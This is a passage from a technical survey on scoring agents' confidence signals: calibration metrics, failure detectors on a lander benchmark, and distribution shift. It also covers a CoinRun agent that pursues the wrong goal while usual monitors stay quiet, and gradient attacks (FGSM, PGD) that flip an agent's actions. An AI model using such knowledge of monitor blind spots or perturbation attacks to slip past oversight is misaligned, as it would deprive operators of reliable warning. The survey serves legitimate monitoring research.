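The first term measures calibration. The second measures how uninformative the signal is. It is zero if each reading always precedes the same outcome, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if every group is half successes and half failures. In normal conditions the calibration term is zero, so the whole 0.122 comes from the second term. After the shift, the calibration term is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.146 and the second term is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.232.

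An engineer with these records could relabel 0.9 as 0.5 and 0.5 as 0.2. That would remove the 0.146 but leave the 0.232, since half of the 80 episodes will still fail and the new label doesn't show which half. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about value functions, whose forecasts are in points. It defines a value function v as calibrated if, across all states that v gives the same value, the average of r + γv(s′) equals that value. Relabelling can correct a systematic error within such a group, but it can't recover information lost when the agent reduced the state to one number.

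### Ranking successes above failures

AUROC ignores the scale and looks only at the order. It is the probability that a random success has a higher reading than a random failure, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives the version with half credit for ties:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

The normal episodes contain 82 successes and 18 failures, which make 1,476 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher reading in 720 pairs, and 676 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (720 + 338)/1,476, or about 0.72. After the shift, the success has the higher reading in 640 of 2,464 pairs, and 1,664 are ties, so the AUROC is about 0.60.

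The table adds the relabelled forecasts and a forecaster that always gives 0.44, the success rate after the shift.

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0 | 0.122 | 0.72 |
| After the shift | 0.38 | 0.378 | 0.60 |
| After the shift, relabelled as 0.5 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.232 | 0.60 |
| After the shift, always 0.44 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.50 |

The constant forecast does as well as the relabelled one on ECE. It also does much better than the original predictor on the Brier score, although it can't identify which episodes are risky. The original predictor beats the constant forecast on AUROC, but relabelling leaves its AUROC unchanged, so AUROC doesn't reflect a 38-point calibration error. Each score can mislead on its own. The Brier score comes closest to covering both calibration and discrimination, but it also changes with the success rate. A constant forecast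 would score 0.148 in normal conditions and 0.246 after the shift, so a Brier score should be compared with the constant forecast's score under the same conditions.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report a real example of a constant forecaster in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They ran language models on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has 50 steps to finish a task, and asked at every step for the chance of success. The models were prompted for the task, not trained on it by reward. The forecasts from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, had an ECE of 0.65 and an AUROC of 0.29, well below chance. Recalibration with isotonic regression, which can change the forecasts' values but not reverse their order, reduced the ECE to almost zero. It did so by flattening the forecasts until they carried no information. The AUROC was then 0.498, and the Brier score of 0.098 matched that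 of a constant forecast. Judged by ECE alone, the recalibrated forecasts were the best of the four sets compared.

### False alarms and late alarms

AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, but an operator has to pick one. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of good cases that set off the alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the bad ones. In the example, an alarm at a reading of 0.5 catches 10 of the 18 failures in normal conditions and 16 of the 56 after the shift. To catch 95%, the alarm must also go off at 0.9, which means it goes off in every episode. The false-positive rate is then 100% in both conditions, even though the AUROC is respectable in one of them.

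Researchers use this score's name for two opposite measures, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* explains. Some fix the detection rate at 95% and count false alarms, while others accept 95% of normal cases and count the abnormal cases that are wrongly accepted. Mittag and colleagues use the first measure. For the lander's stuck engine, the detector with the best AUROC (0.92) had a false-positive rate of 51%.

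A correct alarm may still come too late. Mittag and colleagues define detection delay as the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. If a flight has no alarm, they record a delay of 334, the number of steps remaining. Averaged over nine kinds of fault, the detector with the highest AUROC (0.874) had the longest delay of the eight detectors, 272 steps. The detector with the second-highest AUROC (0.839) took 49. The slow detector relies on prediction error, and its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal flights set aside to choose it. Its scores during a fault were usually higher than at the same moment of a normal flight, which is all that AUROC measures, but they often stayed below the threshold. A lower threshold would bring earlier alarms but also more false ones.

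An average delay also doesn't distinguish late alarms from missing ones. A detector that raised the alarm after 24 steps in a fifth of the flights and never in the rest would average 272 steps too. A short delay alone doesn't mean much either, since a detector that goes off at random will often be early. The fastest detector had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on the fault that altered the craft's motion only when it fired its main engine.

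### Handing over the doubtful cases

If the agent can pass some episodes to a person or a backup controller, the natural score is the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses "coverage" for the share of cases the system keeps and "selective risk" for the error rate among those. Our agent fails in 18% of normal episodes if it keeps them all, but if it hands over the 20 with a reading of 0.5, it fails in 10% of those it keeps. After the shift, the same rule lowers the failure rate from 56% to 50%, while an operator who had set the rule in normal conditions would expect 10%.

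The usual summary is the area under the curve,

AURC = (1/N) Σ R_i,

where R_i is the failure rate among the i most confident episodes. With ties broken at random, the area is about 0.11 in normal conditions and 0.51 after the shift. It is very sensitive to the top of the ranking: in a set of 100, a failure in the most confident episode adds about 519 times as much as one in the least confident.

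Most of the rise from 0.11 to 0.51 comes from the agent failing more often, so it is weak evidence about the agent's confidence. A common correction subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reports that the corrected area still depends on overall accuracy. In the example, a constant forecast provides no ranking in either condition, but its corrected area rises from 0.16 before the shift to 0.36 after it. Two points on the curve, at coverages the operator might use, are easier to interpret than the area. They still don't account for the problems caused by handing over halfway through a task, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation for agents, since work may be half finished and some actions can't be undone.

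### Scoring forecasts during an episode

So far there has been one reading per episode. A success predictor gives a new one at every step, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues score these with a sequential Brier score,

BS(t) = E[(f(h_t) − Y)²],

where h_t is again the history up to step t and Y the outcome.

To see which forecast does best, take one particular history and let p be the probability that an episode with that history ends in success. A forecast f has an expected squared error of

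p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest at f = p. The best forecast at each step is therefore P(Y = 1 | h_t), the chance of success given everything so far. When the only reward is one undiscounted point for success at the end, this probability is the policy's value function, so any method that learns value functions can also calibrate forecasts.

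Temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction toward the next one, works here because the current chance of success equals the average chance at the next step. Suppose that p is 0.7 now and will be 0.9 or 0.5 at the next step, with equal probability. Final outcomes are ones and zeros that average 0.7, with a variance of 0.21. Correct next-step predictions also average 0.7, but their variance is only 0.04, so a predictor trained on them needs fewer episodes to settle. However, if the next step's prediction is wrong, so is the target for the current one.

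With the same numbers, the best possible Brier score falls from 0.21 before the step to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17 after it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proves that, in general, the best attainable score can't get worse as more of the episode becomes visible. If a predictor's score rises as a fixed set of episodes unfolds, the predictor is using the added information poorly.

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues took a predictor that reads the internal activity of OpenVLA, a robot policy, and switched its training to temporal differences. On simulated tasks that the predictor hadn't trained on, its Brier score improved from 0.255 to 0.218, but its AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.69 to 0.65. OpenVLA succeeded in 52% of episodes on these tasks, and a constant forecast of 0.52 would have a Brier score of about 0.25, so the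 original predictor was no better than a constant by that measure. Across all their trained predictors, lower Brier scores did tend to go with higher AUROCs, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

An episode's length can reveal its outcome. In these simulated tasks, an episode stops at success or after 520 steps, so one that is still running late on is probably failing, and a predictor could look skilful just by counting steps. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore compute AUROC only up to the length of each task's shortest episode. Their plots of the Brier score, however, place each reading at a fraction of the episode's final length, which is unknown while the episode is running. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of knowing the final length in a test where a language model looked up articles to answer 300 questions. A baseline that used only the current step number had an AUROC of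 0.56, and adding the final length raised it to 0.65.

Pooling all the steps into one score can hide errors that cancel. In the same test, the model stated its chance of a correct final answer at each of up to six steps, and the pooled ECE was 0.125. The model understated its success rate by 17 percentage points at the first step and overstated it by 32 points at the sixth, which only 15 episodes reached. Isotonic recalibration on the pooled steps cut the ECE to 0.028 but increased the sixth-step overstatement to 41 points. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap at each step, because a monitor would have to act late in an episode.

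Pooling steps also gives long episodes more weight. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 32% of its household episodes, but these were short and supplied only 11% of the steps. A forecast calibrated over steps would have greatly underestimated how often episodes succeeded.

### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated episodes

Some systems state a confidence in each step, but multiplying these confidences does not reliably give the chance that the whole episode succeeds, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a single coin flip and an agent that has to get two steps right. If both steps succeed only when the coin lands heads, a confidence of 0.5 in each is correct and the product is 0.25, but the episode succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the confidences are still correct and the product is the same, but the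 episode never succeeds.

The missing quantity is the correlation ρ between the steps. With success rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time have a joint success rate of 81% if they are independent and 85.5% if their correlation (ρ) is 0.5. The difference grows over many steps. In the ALFWorld household simulation, Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it left the agent no further from its goal. For one model, the product of the success rates of the first 20 steps was 0.49, but the share of episodes with no wrong step by then was 0.62. At 50 steps, the product was 0.14 and the share was 0.27.

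Correlation of this kind makes the product too low, so it can't explain an agent's overconfidence about whole tasks, but overconfidence at individual steps can. In chains of four unrelated maths problems answered in one conversation, a model got all four right 42% of the time. The product of its actual success rates was 37%, and the product of its stated confidences was 84%. Correlation therefore accounts for a 5-point underestimate, while overconfidence at the steps added 47 points to the estimate.

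Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success also assumes that an episode succeeds only if every step does, which is untrue of an agent that can repair its mistakes. One fix is to count a step as successful if the task can still be completed after it. Multiplication is then correct, provided that each probability is conditional on success so far. But nobody can observe during the episode whether the task can still be completed, and estimating this is as hard as forecasting the outcome directly. Scoring the forecast for the whole episode against its outcome is simpler because it needs no step labels.

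### How many episodes does a score need?

The worked example has only two readings, so its bins are obvious, but real forecasts take many values, and the choice of bins affects the ECE. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) explains that opposite errors cancel when there are too few bins. Suppose that 50 episodes with a forecast of 0.6 succeed 80% of the time and 50 with a forecast of 0.8 succeed 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.2 if each forecast has its own bin, but zero if they share one, because the average forecast and the overall success rate are both 70%.

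If there are too many bins, each holds too few episodes, and random variation can look like miscalibration. A calibrated forecast of 0.9 will show an average gap between forecast and observed frequency of about 0.07 in a bin of ten episodes and about 0.03 in a bin of 80. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the number of samples. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) offers a corrected estimator of the squared calibration error. The number of samples it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the ordinary estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of bins.

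Failures are usually scarce, which makes the scores less certain. In the normal episodes, 8 of the 80 with a reading of 0.9 failed, and a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 82% to 95%. The ECE of exactly zero is therefore partly luck. The AUROC of 0.72 has an interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.84, and around nine-tenths of the estimate's variance comes from having only 18 failures. The drop in AUROC to 0.60 after the shift could therefore be noise, but the rise in ECE to 0.38 is much too large to be noise. Searching for failures would produce more of them but would also change the mix of episodes.

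A hundred episodes of 400 steps give 40,000 readings but only 100 outcomes, and neighbouring readings are nearly the same, so recording more steps doesn't make up for having few episodes. The bootstrap estimates a score's uncertainty by drawing a new sample from the data with replacement, recomputing the score and repeating this perhaps 2,000 times. If it draws individual steps, it treats all 40,000 readings as independent. For a reading that stayed constant through each episode, the interval would be 20 times too narrow. Drawing whole episodes, with all their steps, avoids this. In the question-answering test of Lin and colleagues, where episodes averaged 3.2 steps, the two methods gave similar margins for the ECE, ±0.032 by episode and ±0.027 by step, but the gap widens as episodes get longer. Lin and colleagues also refitted every fitted forecast in each new sample, which roughly doubled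 the intervals of the two forecasts that mattered most to their comparison.

The right unit to draw depends on what the episodes share. For the household games, Lin and colleagues drew whole games because they had played each one several times. Mittag and colleagues drew pairs, each made up of a faulty flight and its fault-free twin. Comparing the two keeps a detector from getting credit for scores that rise late in every flight. But all their flights used one trained agent, so their intervals don't show how the detectors would do on another agent trained in the same way.

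Scoring a confidence signal takes several training runs. Agarwal and Castro (2022), in *RLiable*, warn that results from a handful of runs can differ greatly from those of new runs. They recommend drawing runs separately within each task, so that three runs on each of 26 Atari games provide 78 scores. More runs are often impractical, since five on each of 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days of processor time. When they re-examined published comparisons on Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, some of the claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of appearing in a given run.

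## What happens to confidence when the simulated world changes?

In most tests of confidence under distribution shift, the tester picks a change, such as a new game level, stronger gravity or a noisy sensor, without regard to the agent's weaknesses. The agent runs in both the normal world and the changed one, and the tester compares its confidence readings. The usual score is again an AUROC, but here it is the chance that a random state from the changed world looks more uncertain or abnormal than a random state from the normal one. A signal can score well and still predict failure poorly, because agents cope with some changes and not others.

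### Early tests of the agent's own uncertainty

In a 2020 test on CoinRun, Sedlmeier and colleagues compared policy entropy with three detectors that use only the screen image. One was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar screens and so should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The other two used generative adversarial training. Over eight runs, the median AUROC was 0.65 for the autoencoder and 0.65 and 0.69 for the adversarial detectors. Policy entropy had the lowest median (0.63) when measured on the fully trained policy and the highest (0.74) when measured on the copy saved after the first update.

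Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the screens and later concentrates on those that matter for the score. If they are right, learning to play well makes a policy worse at detecting what is new. But eight runs are too few to settle the ranking, and in one of them an adversarial detector beat even the early copy.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested disagreement signals on three small tasks: CartPole, Pendulum (in which the agent swings a rod upright) and the video game Pong. In CartPole they multiplied or divided one physical quantity at a time, such as gravity or pole length, by up to 10, and in Pendulum by up to 20. In Pong they corrupted the images with noise, blur or coarse pixels. They compared ensembles, dropout and DropConnect, a variant of dropout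 that switches off random connections instead of units.

In the best of repeated trials, ensembles scored highest on CartPole (0.993) and Pong (0.910), and dropout scored highest on Pendulum (0.727). The CartPole score comes from a pole four times the normal length. Over five trials with that pole, the ensemble averaged 0.883 and DropConnect 0.880. On Pendulum, the scores are hard to compare because the ensemble's come from shorter or lighter rods, while dropout's come from longer or heavier rods or stronger gravity. On Pong, the ensemble led in seven of eleven conditions, including all those with blur, and DropConnect led in the four with lighter noise. The ensembles' results varied less between trials.

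The benchmark includes only altered worlds in which the agent failed, so it tests whether a signal responds to damaging changes but not how often harmless changes trigger it.

In 2022, Bykovets and colleagues moved to harder tasks and to agents trained with PPO. For four simulated robots, they drew 50 random combinations of gravity, friction, body dimensions and similar settings, and let the agent act for 100 steps in each. For four Atari games, they took recorded play from advanced levels that their agents weren't good enough to reach. The table averages their AUROCs over each group of four.

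| Method | Robots, disagreement on actions | Robots, disagreement on values | Atari, disagreement on actions | Atari, disagreement on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masksembles | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Dropout | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DropConnect | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Masksembles, the compromise between dropout and an ensemble, was the only method to do reasonably well in every column. The largest action probability and the entropy averaged 0.51 and 0.49 on the Atari games, roughly chance level. The ensemble's lead on CartPole and Pong didn't carry over to PPO, and its good averages on the robots are partly due to the collapsed walking policy described earlier.

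Averages also hide cases where uncertainty tended to be lower after the physics changed. On Ant, the four-legged robot, the ensemble's disagreement on values had an AUROC of 0.17, meaning that a random state from the altered physics had *less* disagreement than a random normal state 83% of the time. Dropout scored 0.31 on the same robot. Either measure would have misled an operator who used it as an alarm, because it tended to indicate more confidence after the change.

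While tuning their methods, Bykovets and colleagues used a quicker test that added random noise to the observations. They noticed that this produced more obvious abnormal states than altered physics or new levels did. A method that only has to detect noise may therefore look better than it is, and later results on the lander suggest this too.

### Nine faults on one lander

In the lander benchmark of Mittag and colleagues, the same trained agent flew every flight, so different kinds of change can be compared with the agent held fixed. Eight detectors, each fitted to the same 30 normal flights, scored every step. The benchmark included nine faults, with 20 faulty flights for each. For each fault, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC, its false-alarm rate when set to catch 95% of the faulty steps, and its average delay out of a possible 334 steps.

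| Fault | How it was applied | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all readings | Edited recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Edited recording | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Edited recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings jump to a new range | Edited recording | Density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
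| Readings arrive late | Edited recording | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck engine | Live flight | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements enlarged | Live flight | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements enlarged gradually | Live flight | Prediction error | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | Live flight | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

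The four easiest faults make individual readings, or short runs of them, look strange. For example, the noise affects all eight readings, including the two leg contacts, which are always exactly 0 or 1 in a normal flight. Any value in between reveals the fault, so this is probably an easier test than noise on the position alone. Late readings are much harder to detect because each one was correct a few steps earlier and looks wrong only when compared with the commands and readings around it.

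The hardest fault to detect, with an AUROC of 0.636, enlarges the craft's movement only on steps when the agent fires the main engine. Part of the difficulty comes from the scoring, because Mittag and colleagues label every step after the fault starts as faulty, even when the engine is off. If the engine fired on 30% of steps, a detector that recognised all of those and was at chance on the rest would score only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The labels are only part of the explanation, though. The detector's delay of 334 steps means that it never raised an alarm during any of the 20 flights.

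A single AUROC for "changed dynamics" also depends heavily on how large a change the tester chose. For the fault that enlarges all movements, the prediction-error detector scored 0.608 when movements were 15% larger than normal, 0.826 when they were 60% larger, and 0.927 when they were 2.2 times normal size. The table reports the last of these scores.

When all movements were enlarged, the prediction-error detector ranked the steps well but took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm. A detector based on window statistics scored nearly as high (0.899) but took only 27 steps.

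### A detector that finds faults in normal flights

The AUROCs above depend on a correction that other studies could use too. A detector's score can rise or fall over a flight even if nothing goes wrong, because a lander that is descending quickly at step 50 may be hovering or resting on the ground by step 300. Simply comparing a detector's scores before and after a fault begins can therefore confuse these normal changes with the effect of the fault.

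Mittag and colleagues used a null baseline to test whether a detector's score depends on time. They took flights without a fault, labelled everything from step 166 onward as faulty, and computed the AUROC. A detector whose score doesn't depend on time should get 0.5. The detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly a flight moves away from the most similar stretches of normal flights, got 0.812. Its uncorrected average on flights with a fault was 0.901, but it could get most of that score without a fault.

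The correction compares the detector's scores on each faulty flight from step 166 onward with its scores at the same steps of the fault-free twin, so any drift over time affects both sets of scores. With this correction, the average for Lyapunov divergence falls from 0.901 to 0.539, while the average for prediction error falls only from 0.935 to 0.874. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) had already proposed same-seed runs as controls, but to measure how much a shift reduces return rather than to test detectors.

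| Detector | What raises its score | Average matched AUROC | AUROC with no fault | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The craft moves differently from the models' forecasts | 0.874 | 0.675 | 272 |
| Window statistics | Recent steps have unusual averages, slopes or variation | 0.839 | 0.642 | 49 |
| Density | Similar states were rare in normal flights | 0.730 | 0.376 | 163 |
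| Model disagreement | Several models forecast different movements | 0.720 | 0.669 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | The network rebuilds its input badly | 0.705 | 0.457 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The state is far from the average normal one | 0.649 | 0.661 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | The flight moves away from similar normal ones | 0.539 | 0.812 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Small deviations add up over time | 0.495 | 0.637 | 146 |

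Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. The density detector's 0.376 means its score tends to fall during a normal flight, so an uncorrected comparison would understate how well it detects a fault that begins partway through. Six of the eight detectors drift upward, which is reason to distrust any uncorrected before-and-after comparison of an agent's confidence. A success predictor, for instance, might well become less certain towards the end of every long episode.

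### Watching the flight is not reading the agent

None of these detectors measures the agent's own network. One measures disagreement between models, but those models are separate from the agent. An AUROC of 0.999 for sensor noise therefore shows that the flight record looked abnormal, not that the policy became less certain.

For the five faults applied to recordings, the policy couldn't have become less certain, because it never received the altered readings. The agent experienced the other four faults, and its action values may have changed in response, but the benchmark doesn't score those values. One could use the paired flights to test for such a change, by comparing the gap between the lander's two highest action values at the same steps of each faulty flight and its twin.

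The density detector was best at detecting the stuck engine, but it has no information about engines. It responded because the fault pushed the craft into positions and speeds that were rare in normal flights. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading this as a diagnosis of the engine. If an agent were good enough to hold the craft near its normal path despite the fault, the fault would be harder to detect this way, so an operator couldn't treat the lack of an alarm as proof that the engine worked.

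### The same change affects agents differently

A detector that responds only to a change in the environment would give the same warning whichever agent was in control, but the same change can affect agents differently, as the grid-world experiments of Wibowo and colleagues show. They trained DQN, PPO and A2C agents for 250 episodes, then changed one component of the world and let the agents keep learning for another 150. A2C is a simpler actor-critic method that lacks PPO's limit on the size of each policy update. The table shows the success rate over the last 50 episodes, averaged over five runs.

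| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of view shifted | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| Obstacles start to move | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| Agent starts on another side | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| Action scores rounded | 77% | 78% | 83% |
| Rewards changed | 68% | 61% | 62% |

Each of the three agents ranks first for at least one component, but the same agent ranks first in every row on a combined score that also counts average performance and speed of recovery. The smaller gaps, particularly those in the last two rows, are weak evidence because the runs varied so much.

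These figures combine the damage from the change with what the agent learned afterwards. The agents also started from different levels, with success rates of 96% for DQN, 81% for A2C and 73% for PPO just before the change. PPO evidently hadn't finished learning, since it did better after the shift in its field of view than before. Wibowo and colleagues report an immediate effect, measured before the agent can learn from the new conditions, but they compute it from a 50-episode moving average, which one episode can change by at most two percentage points. DQN fell by the full two points when its starting side changed, so it failed the first changed episode in all five runs.

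The experiments measure success and recovery, not confidence, so they can't show whether DQN was less certain than PPO in the conditions that hurt it more. They do show that, with moving obstacles, a useful confidence signal would have given a much stronger warning for PPO than for DQN, even though both faced the same change.

### Harmless changes that raise alarms

A detector that perfectly separates changed worlds from unchanged ones can still be poor at predicting when an agent will fail. Suppose an agent meets 100 changed worlds and fails in 20 of them. A detector set to catch 95% of changes will raise an alarm in about 19 of the 20 worlds where the agent fails and 76 of the 80 where it doesn't. Only a fifth of its alarms would come before a failure, even if its AUROC for detecting change were 1.

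The studies above treat harmless changes differently. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro leave them out. Bykovets and colleagues count every state from an altered world as one that the signal should flag, even if the robot still walks well. Sedlmeier and colleagues do the same with new CoinRun levels, including any that the agent could complete. However, they say it would be extremely valuable to separate three groups of states: those seen in training, those the policy can handle anyway, and those it can't handle.

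In Stan's small CartPole experiment, a rule declares the environment different if the average spread of predicted returns exceeds its normal level by more than 0.01. The rule correctly ignored poles of length 0.45 and 0.55, which are close to the training length of 0.5. But it flagged a very short pole that the agent could still balance, because the spread rose by 0.41.

It also flagged every pole of length 2 or more, which the agent often failed to balance. The smallest rise among these was 0.85, so a threshold of 0.6 would have separated the harmful long poles from the harmless short one. That is encouraging, but this threshold was chosen after seeing the results, for one trained agent and a handful of lengths. The measurement also wouldn't work as a live alarm, because Stan averages the spread over the second half of each episode, and no one knows where that half begins until the episode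 is over.

In the driving simulator CARLA, a single agent can handle one change well and fail under another. Wibowo and colleagues compiled published scores for agents that didn't learn any further after training. An agent trained with a method called SVEA scored about 90 in training and 98 in mildly different weather and lighting, but 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts. An alarm would have been essential for the new roads but a nuisance for the weather. A detector trained on camera images might easily react more strongly to the weather change, because it alters nearly every pixel.

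To test for this, a benchmark would need to include both harmful and harmless changes and record how the agent performed under each. The AUROC could then measure how well a signal separates harmful changes from harmless ones, so that detecting a change would not by itself raise the score.

### Competent at the wrong goal

Some changes leave an agent's skills intact but lead it to use them for the wrong goal. In the ordinary version of CoinRun, a well-known example, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so training rewards "get the coin" and "get to the far right" equally. If someone moves the coin, an agent that learned to get to the far right will jump over the obstacles, avoid the enemies and run past the coin to the end of the level.

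Perhaps none of the usual signals would give a warning. The agent has learned where to go, so the probabilities of its chosen actions may stay as high as ever. Its value function may forecast a reward as it nears the right-hand edge, because the reward always came there before. A model that predicts the game's movements would stay accurate, since the physics hasn't changed. A success predictor fitted to ordinary levels would have learned that runs like this one succeed. A detector that examines the screen might flag a coin in an unusual place, but it couldn't determine that this matters more than an unusual background.

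These are only expectations, because none of the experiments described here measured an agent's confidence when the coin moves. Sedlmeier and colleagues measured entropy in CoinRun, but their new levels came from the ordinary generator, which keeps the coin at the far right.

The nearest experiment is in Galozy (2026), *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, which measures behaviour and return but not confidence. An agent in a small grid world can make a detour to a clue that reveals which of two goals carries the reward. A "probing" policy checks the clue and acts on it, while a "shortcut" policy always heads for the same goal. The shortcut policy earns a high return when that goal is the right one in 90% of episodes. When the goal is right in only 10%, the shortcut policy's return falls sharply and the probing policy's stays steady.

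Both versions of the task occurred before the reversal, and only their frequencies have changed, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar states wouldn't detect the change. Suppose the shortcut policy reaches its chosen goal every time. A forecast of 90% success would be perfectly calibrated before the reversal and 80 percentage points too high after it. Entropy wouldn't help either if both policies are deterministic, since it would be zero for both.

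Galozy proposes a different measurement, which compares the agent's action probabilities at the same observation after two different clues. The "behavioural distance" is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. It is 0 if the clue doesn't change the probabilities and 2 if the two sets of chosen actions don't overlap. The distance is 0 for the shortcut policy and 2 for the probing policy.

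A small distance puts a limit on how well the agent can do. Let the two clues call for different actions, and let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the agent takes the right action after each. If the distance is at most ε, no action's probability can change by more than ε between the clues. After the second clue, the agent must therefore still give the first clue's action a probability of at least p₀ − ε. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1,

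(p₀ − ε) + p₁ ≤ 1, so the smaller of p₀ and p₁ is at most (1 + ε)/2.

When the distance is 0, the agent takes the right action no more than half the time after at least one of the clues. If a wrong action lowers the return by at least Δ, the agent's expected return after that clue is at least Δ/2 below the maximum.

Ordinary training can reduce this distance without a visible drop in return. Galozy first trained an agent with memory on an even mix of the two cases, and it learned to act on the clue. Training then continued with one case in 98% of episodes. The distance shrank before performance dropped on the reversed mix, while the return on the common mix stayed stable, so monitoring only that return would have missed the change.

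A tester could apply the same idea to CoinRun by showing a trained agent two versions of a screen that differ only in the coin's position. If its action probabilities barely change when the coin's position should alter its route, the agent is probably not pursuing the coin, however confident it is about where to run. But the tester has to suspect beforehand that the agent may be ignoring the coin, and a more complicated task may have many such features to check.

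## How do adversaries expose false confidence?

A tester who changes the gravity or moves a coin has to guess which conditions might make the agent fail. An adversary is a program that searches for those conditions. Some adversaries slightly alter the agent's observations without changing the environment, while others control an opponent that makes only legal moves. Nearly all try to lower the agent's return, and most studies report only how much it fell. The clearest evidence about confidence comes from KataGo, a Go program that predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the games it went on to lose.

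### Altering the observation

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning task, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor γ and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to this model and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each state s has a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show the agent in place of s. One step then runs as follows:

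1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation o from B(s).
3. The agent chooses an action with probabilities π(a|o).
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from the true state s.

B(s) usually contains every observation in which no reading is off by more than a small amount ε. On the lander, the position reading may be wrong by up to ε, but this error doesn't move the craft or change gravity.

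If the policy is fixed, its value under the strongest adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σ π(a|o) E[r + γṼ(s′)],

where the sum runs over the actions and s′ is the next state. The false observation affects only the action probabilities. Everything after the choice of action follows from the true state.

In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best without an adversary always takes the same action in a given state. An adversary that always shows the agent the wrong state makes it take the wrong action every time, and its return falls to zero. Because the policy is deterministic, its entropy stays at zero and can't be used to detect the attack. A policy that acts at random, with the highest possible entropy, still earns some reward under attack because its choices don't depend on what it observes.

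They also prove that no policy need be the best in every state once an adversary is present, and they bound the damage by how much the adversary can change the action probabilities. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct a constant in that bound and give it in this form:

expected loss of return ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² × average of D(s).

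R is the largest absolute reward. D(s) is the largest change the adversary can cause in the action probabilities at s, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The average is over the states the policy visits when nobody attacks it. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 20,000. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no attack could reduce the return by more than 200, and the bound is informative only if D averages less than 0.01. The bound is mainly useful as a guide to training, because it gives a reason to keep the action probabilities steady when the observation changes a little.

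### Finding a harmful change

Many attacks use the gradient of the agent's network, which gives the effect of a small change in each input on the output. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method,

õ = o + ε sign(∇L),

where L is a loss that the attacker wants to increase and the gradient is taken with respect to the observation o. The attack moves every reading by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent splits the move into smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. A third method changes only the most influential readings. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, provide all three in a software library, with ten steps as the default for the second and two readings at a time for the third.

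An adversary can reverse an agent's decision with a change too small to matter as random noise. Suppose the agent's preference for the right action over a wrong one is an equally weighted sum of n readings. Random errors of +ε or −ε mostly cancel, so their typical combined effect grows with √n. If the errors all push the same way, their combined effect grows with n. It is therefore √n times as large, which is 2.8 times for the lander's eight readings and 111 times for a small colour image made up of 12,288 numbers. Real networks often behave roughly like weighted sums when their inputs change only slightly.

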